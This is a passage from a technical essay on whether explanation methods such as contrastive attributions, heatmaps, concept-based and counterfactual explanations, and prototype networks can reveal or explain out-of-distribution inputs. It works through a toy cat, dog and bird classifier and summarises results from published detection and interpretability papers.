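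The eyes in the four-feature classifier are evidence of this kind. Removing them from the cat photo lowers each logit by 2, from 7, 5 and 0 to 5, 3 and −2. The probabilities and the leads don't change, so every contrastive explanation stays the same, but the energy score falls from 7.13 to 5.13.

The energy score can be split into a part that contrasts depend on and a part that they don't. For every class, ln p_k equals z_k minus the energy score. Averaging this over the K classes and rearranging gives

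$$s_{\text{energy}}=\bar z-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ln p_k$$

where z̄ is the mean logit. The second term depends only on the probabilities, and so only on the differences between logits.

| Input | Mean logit | Second term | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 3.13 | 7.13 |
| Cat without eyes | 2 | 3.13 | 5.13 |
| Broom, whisker value 3 | 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Rabbit | 4 | 3.13 | 7.13 |

The broom has a lower energy score than the cat only because its mean logit is lower. The score's second term is higher for the broom. A full set of contrasts would account for all the probabilities but leave out the mean logit, the only number here that makes the broom look less normal than the cat.

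Wang and Wang consider this cancellation an advantage of contrastive explanations, because attributions for a single class can change when the prediction doesn't. They are right if the aim is to explain the prediction, but the cancellation is a drawback for finding out whether any class fits. The mean logit isn't a reliable guide to that either, because training doesn't determine it.

### How much of this applies to deep networks

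In a deep network, a feature rarely supports all classes equally. In Dietterich and Guyer's network, each feature's weights nearly cancelled out across the classes, so the mean logit could hardly vary. If fur supports every dog breed there, it must count against other classes. A contrast with the class "golf ball" would then include the fur.

The more common problem is that the explanation leaves out evidence the fact and the foil share, even if other classes don't share it. Fur adds three points to both cat and dog, so it cancels when dog is the foil. A picture of only whiskers would have logits of 2, 0 and 0, and its explanation for "cat rather than dog" would be the same as for the whole cat, with two points for the whiskers and nothing else. When the foil is a similar runner-up, much of the evidence that the picture shows an animal therefore cancels, and weighted contrast has almost the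 same effect.

Ordinary attributions keep more of this evidence. Someone familiar with a typical cat's attributions might notice that the broom gets nothing for fur or eyes. With dog as the foil, the contrastive explanations for the cat and the broom both consist of whiskers alone, and they would look identical if the software scaled each one to the full colour range. Neither kind of explanation can distinguish the rabbit from the cat, because their feature values match.

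Asking "why cat rather than none of these?" could help, but most methods don't allow "none of these" as the foil. Prabhushankar and colleagues define contrast as the difference between two known quantities and require the foil to be a class that the network has learned. An "other" class could provide the missing foil. In the example based on Rashid and colleagues' method, where the logit for "other" is half the sum of the squared features, the eyes add 2 to the cat logit and 0.5 to the "other" logit, so they would get 1.5 points in an explanation of why cat beat "other".

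### A correct explanation of a wrong label

For the broom, the explanation of "cat rather than dog" is the whiskers. This describes the classifier accurately, because cat's whole lead over dog comes from the bristles and would disappear without them, but it is false of the broom, which has no whiskers.

An explanation of an output identifies what caused the program to produce it, while a justification of a label gives reasons to believe the label is right. Researchers often treat the two as the same. Prabhushankar and colleagues, for instance, describe visual explanations as arguments that "justify the predictions made by neural networks".

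When an input belongs to one of the classes, what caused the label is usually also a reason to believe it. Among cats, dogs and birds, for example, whiskers are a good sign of a cat. That reasoning assumes the photo shows one of the three animals, which the explanation doesn't test. Li and colleagues warn that a network trained on cats and dogs may label an airplane "cat". A faithful contrastive explanation of that label would highlight whatever the airplane shares with cats and leave out everything that makes it an airplane.

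Van Fraassen pointed out that a why-question can rest on a false presupposition. "Why did the classifier label this 'cat' rather than 'dog'?" presupposes only that the classifier chose that label, which it did, so one can answer by pointing to the whiskers. But "Why is this a cat rather than a dog?" presupposes that the input is a cat, and the right response is that it is neither. Explanation software answers the question about the label, but a user may easily mistake the result for an answer to the question about the input. A more accurate heatmap wouldn't prevent this, since the explanation of the output was already accurate.

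The label "whiskers" adds to the confusion because the feature also responds to bristles. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) examines a similar mismatch in real networks. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a network's internal activity as a small number of active concepts, which researchers can then label. The paper reports that the active concepts fit in-distribution pictures better than OOD pictures. A user who saw the concept "whiskers" next to a picture of a broom might notice the mismatch, but would probably have noticed already that "cat" was wrong.

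The explanation is useful to someone who already knows the label is wrong. A developer who sees the bristles highlighted learns that the network confuses them with whiskers and can add brooms to the training data. The risk is mainly to users who can't judge the label themselves.

### Do heatmaps look different for unfamiliar pictures?

If heatmaps looked obviously wrong for unfamiliar inputs, they would at least warn the user. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they do, using pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST. It compared heatmaps from a network trained on clothing with heatmaps from three networks for which the clothing was out-of-distribution: one trained on handwritten digits, one on birds and dogs, and one on ImageNet.

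They compared the heatmaps in two ways. Structural similarity measures how alike two images look, with 1 for identical images. Rank correlation measures whether two heatmaps put the pixels in the same order of importance, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. These are the averages over 190 pictures for four of the 15 methods, each compared with the heatmap from the clothing network:

| Method | Similarity, digit network | Rank correlation, digit network | Similarity, ImageNet network | Rank correlation, ImageNet network |
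|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Many of the heatmaps looked alike even though their pixel rankings were almost unrelated. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise caution about judging a network by looking at its heatmaps. For 12 of the 15 methods, similarity was lowest with the ImageNet network, and PatternAttribution showed almost none, although Adebayo and colleagues single out that network for visual similarity.

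FashionMNIST pictures show one item on a plain black background, so heatmaps that follow the outline of a shirt will look alike whichever network produced them. Photos with cluttered backgrounds might give different results. The low correlations between pixel rankings are also hard to interpret, because the study doesn't compare two networks that were both trained on clothing. Such networks might also rank the pixels differently, in which case the low correlations would have little to do with unfamiliar inputs.

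Other researchers report visible differences between explanations for familiar and OOD inputs. *GAIA* (2023), a paper on detecting OOD inputs from attributions, shows a sensible heatmap for an ImageNet photo and one it calls "meaningless" for a photo from iNaturalist. *NERO* (2025) compares medical images and finds that maps for familiar images concentrate on anatomical landmarks, while maps for OOD images are weaker and more diffuse. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often a user could spot an unfamiliar input. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes gradient maps as often noisy and brittle under distribution shift, but a noisy map is a weak warning if maps of familiar images are often noisy too.

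### What people relied on

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 54 people recruited through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom reported some experience with machine learning. Participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photos of dogs with the network's labels and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the network for sale. Each heatmap came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture) or Integrated Gradients.

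In the out-of-distribution condition, a normal network that knew ten dog breeds labelled dogs of other breeds. Participants didn't recommend the network, and they mainly cited its wrong labels, not the heatmaps, as the reason. Their ratings didn't differ significantly between the three heatmap methods. For breeds it knew, the same kind of network got median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with these methods.

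In another condition, the heatmaps were the main sign of trouble. The researchers trained a network on photos in which each breed always had the same background, such as snow for Great Pyrenees, and tested it on similar photos, so its labels were probably mostly right, but it could rely on the background. Most participants said the heatmap didn't highlight the part they expected, yet the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, and some participants still recommended the network. Participants were much firmer in rejecting networks that gave wrong labels.

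Adebayo and colleagues caution that participants may have relied on the labels because they could recognise dog breeds, and might not do so in a task where they had no expertise. This limits what we can conclude from the study about OOD inputs. Someone who can't tell whether a tissue sample shows any of the listed diseases can't notice that its label is wrong, and the heatmap may be the only visible evidence. Participants also judged whole networks rather than individual pictures, and every condition included heatmaps, so the study doesn't measure how people would have done without them.

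### Detecting unknown inputs from gradients

A program may be able to measure the difference even if people can't see it. Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, calculated the gradients for a made-up label that marks every class as correct, and used them to separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures. They reported that this worked better in most cases than methods based on the network's activations. However, their detector was a second classifier trained on the OOD datasets themselves, an advantage a detector wouldn't have in practice.

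Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, removed the need for a second classifier with a method called GradNorm. It starts with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between equal probabilities for every class and the network's own probabilities. This equals the second term of the energy score above minus ln K, so it doesn't depend on evidence that all classes share. GradNorm then calculates how quickly the divergence changes with each weight in the last layer, and adds up the sizes of these gradients. At the standard softmax setting, their formula simplifies to

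$$s_{\text{GradNorm}}=\Bigl(\sum_i |h_i|\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_k \bigl|p_k-\tfrac{1}{K}\bigr|\Bigr)$$

where h_i are the features. A higher score means a more familiar input. For the four-feature classifier, the scores are:

| Input | Feature term | Probability term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 1.09 | 3.28 |
| Cat without eyes | 2 | 1.09 | 2.19 |
| Broom, whisker value 3 | 3 | 1.32 | 3.97 |
| Brick wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

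Removing the eyes lowers the score, but only through the feature term. The broom still counts as more familiar than the cat under GradNorm, because its strong bristle feature makes up for the missing fur and eyes.

Real networks gave better results. With an ImageNet network and four sets of OOD pictures, GradNorm had an average FPR@95 of 54.7%, compared with 71.0% for the energy score and 77.0% for confidence. The feature term alone had 71.0% and the probability term alone had 73.2%, so most of the benefit came from combining them. Using all the classes also mattered. On one set of scenes, a version that used only the predicted class accepted about 48 percentage points more of the OOD pictures.

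GradNorm did worse on larger networks, with FPR@95 rising from 55.8% to 66.2% when Huang and colleagues made the network three times as wide. *GAIA* tested GradNorm on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34 network, where it did worse than plain confidence, at 64.3% against 50.6%.

GradNorm is also weak evidence that explanations reveal unfamiliar inputs. Its gradients measure how the divergence responds to the network's weights, not to parts of the picture, so they can't be displayed as a heatmap. The simplified formula uses only the features and the probabilities, with no gradient calculation. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (2022) argues more generally that detectors of this kind can be reduced to simpler forms and that gradients aren't essential to their performance.

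### Detecting unknown inputs from attributions

*GAIA* is more relevant to explanations, because it uses gradients over the network's internal grids, which methods such as Grad-CAM also use to make heatmaps. It reports that far fewer of these gradients were exactly zero for unknown pictures than for familiar ones, and that the average gradient for each grid was more often extreme. It computes one score from the share of non-zero gradients and another from the averages.

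The average FPR@95 over several sets of OOD pictures was:

| Training data | Confidence | GradNorm | *GAIA*, zeros | *GAIA*, averages | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.6% | 64.3% | 3.3% | 12.7% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.8% | 86.3% | 29.1% | 69.0% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet | 77.0% | 54.7% | 52.9% | 37.4% | 32.2% |

The CIFAR results, from ResNet-34, are strong evidence that attribution gradients can contain information about whether an input is novel. The score based on zeros uses only the predicted class, so this information can be present in the explanation of the predicted label. But a user wouldn't see it, because a heatmap shows a gradient of exactly zero and a very small one in the same colour. On ImageNet, both scores did worse than the best other method, though *GAIA* notes that the other method needs careful tuning and the two scores don't.

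The score based on averages worked much better when it combined all the classes. On ImageNet, its FPR@95 was 37.4% with all the classes and 71.0% with only the predicted class, which was about the same as the energy score's. The all-class version starts from the sum of the logarithms of all the class probabilities. This sum doesn't change when every logit rises by the same amount, so the score's success doesn't come from the shared evidence that contrasts cancel. It more likely comes from the pattern of active neurons, which affects how gradients pass through the network. The four-feature classifier has no such pattern, so the gradient of its cat logit is just cat's weights, whether the input is a cat or a broom.

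According to *GAIA*, unfamiliar pictures produce fewer zeros because the network is uncertain about them. This remains a hypothesis, since the paper's proof shows only that a feature whose gradient is zero throughout must get zero attribution.

The signal was also weakest on the OOD set most similar to CIFAR, where a user would most need it. That set, TinyImageNet, contains small photos of objects. With the CIFAR-100 network, the score based on zeros accepted 63.9% of these photos, compared with 15.7% of house numbers. With another CIFAR-100 network, it accepted 87.1% of the photos, while plain confidence accepted 76.9%. *GAIA* also reports poorer performance on vision transformers, a newer type of image network to which researchers rarely apply these attribution methods.

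Later results follow a similar pattern. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) samples alternative weights for a network and measures how much the class probabilities for each input change. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the version that scores inputs as they arrive was competitive with the best existing detectors but didn't beat them. The offline version beat them only on far-OOD inputs.

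*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) scores an input by its distance from its counterfactual, so one calculation provides both a detector and an explanation. In the four-feature classifier, this distance depends on the leads between classes, so it would be the same for the cat with and without its eyes.

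## Can the rejection of an input be explained?

When a detector rejects a photo, the user's question changes from "why cat rather than dog?" to "why none of these rather than cat?" The classifier's weights aren't enough to explain this, because the rejection also depends on the detector's score and threshold. Two detectors attached to the same classifier can reject the same photo for opposite reasons.

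Suppose that one detector accepts inputs whose maximum logit is at least 6.5. Another accepts inputs whose squared distance from the nearest class average is at most 12, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for every feature, as before. Both accept the average cat and reject the broom with a whisker value of 3. The two inputs differ as follows:

| Feature | Average cat | Broom | Change in maximum logit | Added squared distance |
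|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0 | −3 | 4 |
| Whiskers | 1 | 3 | +4 | 16 |
| Eyes | 1 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| Total | | | −1 | 24 |

The logit detector rejects the broom because it lacks fur and eyes, although the bristles count towards accepting it. The distance detector rejects it mainly because of the bristles. An explanation of the label "cat" would be the same in both cases, so it can't replace an explanation of the rejection. The broom's handle isn't in the table because the classifier has no feature for it.

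### Describing a detector with concepts

Real networks have hundreds of unnamed features, so a table like this one would mean little to a user. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) replaces the features with concepts. It explains five detectors, including confidence, the energy score and the Mahalanobis score, attached to an image network that recognises 50 kinds of animal with 92% accuracy.

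Their program cuts the network at a late layer, where each photo is represented as a grid of feature vectors. It learns 100 directions in this feature space, called concepts, and scores each cell of the grid by how strongly it matches each concept. A small second network estimates the original features from these scores. The rest of the classifier and the detector then run on the estimated features, which shows whether the concept scores preserve the information the detector uses.

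Detection completeness measures how much of the detector's performance survives:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\text{AUROC with rebuilt features}-0.5}{\text{AUROC with original features}-0.5}$$

For example, if a detector's AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.80, completeness is (0.80 − 0.5)/(0.90 − 0.5) = 0.75. A value of 0 means the detector does no better than random guessing when it uses only the concepts. Classification completeness is calculated the same way from the classifier's accuracy, with the accuracy of random guessing in place of 0.5.

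An earlier method by Yeh and colleagues learned concepts for the classifier alone. Choi and colleagues added terms to the training objective that reward accurate rebuilding of the features and of the detector's scores, and compared the results with pictures of places as the OOD inputs:

| Detector | Classification completeness, earlier method | Detection completeness, earlier method | Detection completeness, new method |
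|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.977 | 0.774 | 0.960 |
| Energy score | 0.977 | 0.671 | 0.943 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.990 | 0.715 | 0.961 |

Concepts that were almost sufficient for choosing between animals therefore left out much of the information the detectors needed. With textures as the OOD inputs, the earlier method's completeness for the energy score was only 0.557. Contrastive explanations can have the same gap, because evidence that separates the classes can leave out whether any of them fits the input.

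A high completeness score doesn't guarantee that the concepts reproduce individual decisions, since two detectors can have the same AUROC and reject different pictures. The term that matches the detector's score on each picture reduces this risk. The OOD test pictures were scenes and textures, which are quite unlike animals, so the results don't show whether the concepts would be as complete for an unfamiliar animal.

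### Concepts that separate accepted from rejected pictures

Complete concepts could still be useless to a person if accepted and rejected pictures had similar scores on each one. Choi and colleagues therefore also reward concept separability. For pictures that the classifier puts in the same class, this is

$$J=(\mu_{\text{out}}-\mu_{\text{in}})^{\top}S_w^{-1}(\mu_{\text{out}}-\mu_{\text{in}})$$

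where μ_in and μ_out are the average concept scores of the accepted and rejected pictures, and S_w measures how much the scores vary within each group. Doubling the gap between the averages makes J four times as large, while more variation within the groups makes it smaller.

J has no natural scale, so the paper reports the median relative improvement in J over the earlier method across classes. The new method scored 2.756 for the confidence detector. By this definition the earlier method should score zero against itself, but the paper gives it 0.694, so it is hard to say how large the improvement was.

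Increasing separability can also make concepts harder to understand. A direction that only tracked the detector's score would separate accepted from rejected pictures very well without explaining anything. When Choi and colleagues increased the reward for separability, the example patches for each concept matched it less closely. At the highest setting the average match was 0.768, below the 0.8 they require before showing a patch to users. They conclude that users could hardly understand such concepts, and that designers have to balance separability with ease of understanding.

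The method needs OOD pictures for training. Choi and colleagues used 30,000 everyday photos that contained none of the 50 animals. When they used distorted versions of the animal photos instead, completeness for the energy score fell only from 0.943 to 0.940, so a shortage of OOD pictures may not be a serious obstacle.

### Dolphins, collies and a horse

To explain a rejection, the program first finds the concepts that matter most for the predicted class. It measures how much each concept adds to detection completeness, averaged over the possible sets of other concepts (its Shapley value). It then compares the picture's scores on the most important concepts with the average scores of normal pictures that the detector accepts in that class.

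The main example uses four pictures that the classifier labelled "dolphin". The detector, which used the energy score, correctly accepted one picture and correctly rejected another, but it also accepted an out-of-distribution picture and rejected an in-distribution one. The most important concepts were "dolphin-like skin" and "wavy surface of the sea". The two accepted pictures had concept scores close to the dolphin profile, and the two rejected pictures did not.

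Choi and colleagues consider these concepts consistent with human intuition. But the waves are part of the background, so the explanation may also reveal a weakness in the detector. If it relies on waves, it might reject a dolphin on a beach and accept an unfamiliar object at sea.

The examples for "collie" show how an explanation can change the interpretation of an error. The detector accepted a picture from the collection of places, which counts as a mistake because that collection is supposed to be OOD. But the picture did contain furry dog skin, and its score for "furry dog skin" was as high as a normal collie's. The test set's labels therefore seem to be at least partly at fault.

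In another case, the classifier labelled a horse "collie" and the detector rejected it. Horses were among the 50 known animals, so this also counts as a detection error, but rejecting the horse was better than accepting it as a collie. Choi and colleagues found that classifier mistakes were the most common cause of detection errors. The picture was also unusual compared with the horse profile, which relied on a round brown body and a brown oval face. The researchers suggest adding pictures of horses of other colours to the training data.

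### What would get the input accepted?

A counterfactual can also explain a rejection, if the search looks for an accepted input instead of a different label. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, solve

$$\min_{x'}\;\lVert x-x'\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad r(x')\ge\theta$$

where ‖x − x′‖₁ is the sum of absolute changes, r the certainty score and θ the threshold for acceptance. Their example is a system for early cancer detection that rejects a patient's sample. An explanation might show that some combination of blood values is very unlike what the model has seen before, and a doctor could then check those values.

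The same search gives odd answers for the broom. The logit detector accepts it with a fur value of just 0.17, and the distance detector accepts it if the whisker value drops from 3 to 2. Both answers describe the detectors correctly, but neither change turns the broom into a cat. The explanation shows how to get past the threshold, which helps if the patient's sample was mismeasured but is misleading if the input should stay rejected.

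Artelt and colleagues worked with classifiers that store typical examples of each class, called prototypes, and give an input the class of the nearest one. They tried three certainty scores. Relative similarity compares the squared distance d₊ to the nearest prototype with the squared distance d₋ to the nearest prototype of another class:

$$r(x)=\frac{d_--d_+}{d_-+d_+}$$

The other two scores are the distance from the boundary between the classes and the probability of the most likely class. With the average cat, dog and bird as prototypes, relative similarity is 1 for the average cat and 0.25 for the broom. But the broom is twice as far from the boundary as the cat, so a detector using that distance would reject the cat before the broom. It might not reject the broom at all, in which case there would be no rejection to explain.

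To test the explanations, Artelt and colleagues added noise to a random 30% of the features in four medical and chemical datasets. They selected inputs that the system rejected only after the noise, and checked whether the counterfactuals changed the noisy features. The results for two datasets, with the typical length of the explanations, were:

| Certainty score | Features changed, wine (of 13) | Noisy features found, wine | Features changed, breast cancer (of 30) | Noisy features found, breast cancer |
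|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative similarity | 5.7 | 100% | 12.7 | 99% |
| Distance from boundary | 2.8 | 72% | 4.2 | 45% |
| Highest probability | 12.7 | 100% | 26.0 | 100% |

The explanations for the highest probability included all the noisy features, but only because they changed nearly every feature. The nearest accepted training example, which differed from the input in every feature in these two datasets, also included them all. The results for relative similarity are more impressive, since those explanations changed fewer than half of the features. Explanations based on the boundary were the shortest and missed more noisy features than the others.

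*Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) extends the idea to any classifier by fitting a simple model to the reject option's behaviour near the input. Its counterfactuals were also simple but identified fewer of the relevant features.

### "Even if" explanations

In *Even if*, Artelt and Hammer (2022) look for changes that would still leave the input rejected. They call the result a semifactual. A refused loan applicant, for instance, might learn that the bank would have refused even if they had earned $500 more a month and had no second credit card. The distance detector would still reject the broom even if it had fur and eyes, because the bristles alone add 16 to the squared distance. This shows that the bristles are sufficient for rejection, but a counterfactual that only shrinks them would not.

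The search requires the changed input to remain rejected with at least as much certainty as before. It also favours large changes to few features, since the user learns nothing from a tiny change that makes no difference. To produce several explanations, the program penalises features it has already used.

The method found a valid answer 100% of the time for some combinations of classifier and dataset, but only 40% of the time for one classifier on a set of 118 patients with suspected liver disease. Explanations typically changed about one feature. Artelt and Hammer also warn that someone could use "even if" explanations to persuade people that nothing they do would change a decision.

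The reject option in these experiments was based on conformal prediction, which compares an input with a separate set of labelled examples. For each possible class, it subtracts that class's probability from the highest probability among the others and checks how unusual the result is. The classifier would give the broom a probability of 0.995 for "cat", so the broom would look normal. An "even if" explanation of this reject option can therefore show why an input was ambiguous, but an unfamiliar input that gets a confident label is never rejected, so it gets no explanation.

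### Finding a familiar version of the input

For images, the smallest change that raises a certainty score may be an invisible pattern, as it may be for a change of label. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, avoid this with a generator. CLUE stands for Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations. It looks for the latent code z that minimises

$$H\bigl(y\mid g(z)\bigr)+d\bigl(g(z),x_0\bigr)$$

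where g(z) is the picture generated from the code, H is the classifier's uncertainty about its label, and d is the distance from the original picture x₀. The result should be a realistic picture, similar to the original, that the classifier is sure about. The explanation marks the pixels that differ between the two.

Antorán and colleagues use Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed set. Such a network can be uncertain because the classes overlap or because there was too little training data near the input. Their method, CLUE, can explain either kind of uncertainty. They recommend an ordinary attribution when the network is sure of its label. When it is unsure, they recommend explaining the uncertainty, because the label and any attribution for it may depend on chance factors in training.

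CLUE is limited for OOD inputs because, according to Antorán and colleagues, it returns the closest in-distribution equivalent. A generator trained on cats, dogs and birds can't produce a less ambiguous broom, so it would probably turn the broom into some kind of cat. The difference between the two would show the user which cat features the broom lacks. It might also mark the handle, which has to disappear, but in the same way as every other change.

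The numerical test of CLUE also provides little evidence about such cases. The researchers trained a generative model on real data, treated it as the true source of the data, and drew artificial examples from it to train the classifier. This let them check whether CLUE's changes reduced real ambiguity or merely exploited quirks of the classifier. But the uncertain inputs they explained came from the same generative model, so none belonged to a new class.

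An input may have several such explanations. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) finds sets of different explanations. It also learns a single transformation for a group of uncertain inputs, which avoids a separate search for each.

### One distance for detection and explanation

The methods so far explain a score after someone has chosen it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* builds the score from the counterfactuals themselves. If h is the input's feature vector, μ the average over the training set, and c_y the input's counterfactual for class y, the score is

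$$s(x)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{y\neq\hat y}\frac{\lVert c_y-h\rVert}{\lVert h-\mu\rVert}$$

where ŷ is the predicted class. The detector rejects inputs with low scores. The idea is that unfamiliar inputs tend to lie closer to the boundaries between classes.

If the detector for the four-feature classifier used only distance from the boundaries, it would reject the cat before the broom. The cat's average distance from the boundaries with the other two classes is 0.92, compared with 1.38 for the broom. But the detector divides this distance by the input's distance from the overall average of the training set. If the training set consists of average cats, dogs and birds in equal numbers, the broom is 2.94 from that average and the cat is 0.82. The scores are then 0.47 for the broom and 1.12 for the cat, so the detector would reject the broom first. The counterfactuals don't show this division, although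 it changes which input is rejected first.

The paper reports the following average FPR@95 over four sets of OOD pictures. fDBD is an earlier method that estimates the distances to the boundaries with a fast approximation:

| Known classes | Confidence | fDBD | Counterfactual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 31.5% | 23.8% | 25.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.0% | 51.4% | 13.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | 45.3% | 35.0% | 33.6% |

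The two CIFAR figures for counterfactual distance come from different search methods, each chosen because it did better on that dataset. Swapping the methods gives 29.5% on CIFAR-10 and 22.3% on CIFAR-100, so the choice of method matters, but the advantage on CIFAR-100 remains large.

Here too, results varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. With CIFAR-100, the detector accepted 35.5% of images of places but only 0.04% of images of house numbers, compared with 46.4% of house numbers for the best other method. With ImageNet-200, a subset of 200 ImageNet classes, it accepted 1.6% of one collection of photos and 73.6% of another, called SSB-hard. Plain confidence accepted 66.1% of SSB-hard, although the two methods had almost equal AUROCs there.

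The paper suggests that the detector did well on CIFAR-100 because more classes provide more boundaries to measure. Its tests give this only limited support. Using 25 of the classes instead of all 100 raised the FPR@95 just from 13.8% to 14.9%, though 25 is still more than CIFAR-10 has.

To explain a rejection, the program shows the most similar training pictures from the predicted class, then those from other classes. In one example, a network trained only on the digits 0 to 5 labelled an 8 as a 3. The nearest 3s didn't look much like the input, and some 2s were closer to it in the network's features. In another, the network labelled an oddly written 5 as a 0, but the nearest examples from other classes were 5s that clearly resembled it. A user could conclude that the 8 belonged to a new class and the 5 to a known one.

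The second conclusion is easier to draw from the pictures than the first. A row of 3s and 2s does not identify the input as an 8, and users recognise it only because they already know the digit. A doctor looking at an unfamiliar type of cell would see that it resembled none of the examples, but might not know whether it was a new type or an artefact of sample preparation. The paper acknowledges that it demonstrates the explanations only through selected cases.

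### When a language model doesn't recognise a name

A language model also seems to reject an input when it declines to say where an athlete it doesn't know was born. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for the mechanism in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), using two versions of Gemma 2 with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

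They then took each feature that sparse autoencoders had found in the models and subtracted the share of unknown entities that activated it from the share of known entities that did. Some features were active almost only for known entities, and others almost only for unknown ones. The most general features distinguished known from unknown entities across all four types and appeared in the middle layers. One of these features responded to "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and to the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

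To test whether these features affect refusals, Ferrando and colleagues changed their activity while the models answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the smaller model refuse almost every time. Preventing the model from using that feature greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced them slightly, and in one example the model invented an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it had otherwise declined to answer. The larger model and Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another developer, showed similar but weaker effects.

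This is stronger evidence than a heatmap, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the behaviour changed too. Their changes were about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, so they may exaggerate the feature's usual influence, but the researchers strengthened random features by the same amount for comparison. They also found part of the mechanism, which is that the unknown-entity feature weakens attention to the name in the later parts of the model that normally retrieve facts about it.

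Declining to answer resembles input rejection because both can depend on whether the input is familiar. However, when a question asks for an obscure player's birthplace, the correct city is among the model's possible outputs, and the model lacks the knowledge to choose it. A broom has no correct label on the list of cat, dog and bird. A made-up player is closer to the broom, since no birthplace would be correct. But the experiment classed entities as "unknown" when the model answered questions about them wrongly, so it didn't separate made-up entities from obscure ones.

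A refusal is also one of the model's ordinary outputs, learned from training examples, which makes it more like an added "other" class than a separate detector. The model can give a reason when it refuses, but that reason needn't be the cause. Ferrando and colleagues counted phrases about lacking access to real-time information as refusals. They made the model decline a question about a well-known player by strengthening one feature, so their change caused the refusal, whatever reason the model gave.

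### Can an explanation name what is new?

Whether an explanation can identify what is new about an input depends on where the novelty is represented. A flying squirrel activates the classifier's wing feature and cats don't, so a comparison with the cat profile could show wings as the unusual element. The classifier learned this feature from birds, and only its combination with cat features is new. Concept-based explanations should work well in such cases, as long as the software doesn't list only concepts typical of the predicted class.

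The broom's handle matches no concept. Choi and colleagues include OOD pictures when they learn concepts, so their program could in principle learn one for handles. But the training rewards the program for reproducing the behaviour of the classifier and the detector. If neither responds to handles, learning a concept for them would not increase that reward.

Adding the handle to the explanation would also make it less accurate. Both detectors at the start of this section would reject the broom's bristles without the handle, with the same scores. One detector rejects the broom because it lacks fur and eyes, and the other because it has too many bristles. They would reject any other object with those feature values, such as a hairbrush, for the same reasons. A user who wants to know what the object is needs a system that has learned about more than cats, dogs and birds.

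## Can a classifier be built to give its own reasons for and against each class?

Most of the explanations described so far are calculated separately on a finished classifier, and they can misrepresent how it reached its output. An alternative is to design a classifier whose scores are sums of parts that people can inspect. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduces such a classifier, ProtoPNet, which compares patches of a photo with patches of training photos.

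### From patches to class scores

ProtoPNet starts with the convolutional layers of an ordinary image network, which turn a photo into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers that describes one patch. A prototype is a list of the same length, and Chen and colleagues gave each class ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 for a collection of 200 bird species. The network finds the cell closest to each prototype and converts the squared distance d² between them into a similarity score:

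$$s=\ln\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

The small constant ε keeps the score finite. If ε is 0.0001, the score is 9.2 for a perfect match, 4.6 when d² is 0.01, 0.7 when d² is 1, and almost zero at large distances. The last layer computes a logit for each class as a weighted sum of all the similarity scores. In a photo of a red-bellied woodpecker, for example, the bird's head scored 6.499 against a typical head of that species and its wing scored 4.392 against a typical wing.

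Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes while the last layer's weights stay fixed. Extra terms in the loss pull at least one patch of each photo towards a prototype of the photo's class and push all its patches away from the prototypes of other classes. The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photo of the same class, so that users can see what the network compares the input with. The third stage adjusts the last layer's weights.

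Replacing the prototypes could change some labels. Chen and colleagues prove that it can't change a correct label if the prototypes move only slightly and the top class leads by enough. With ten prototypes per class, their formula requires a lead of about 14 points, so the guarantee covers only clear cases.

The design sacrificed little accuracy. ProtoPNet was built on six ordinary networks and compared with each of them on cropped bird photos. It was 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than four of them and slightly more accurate than the other two. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets together raised the accuracy to 84.8%, close to that of the best ordinary networks at the time, but roughly tripled the number of prototypes a user would have to inspect.

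### Should a match with another class count against this one?

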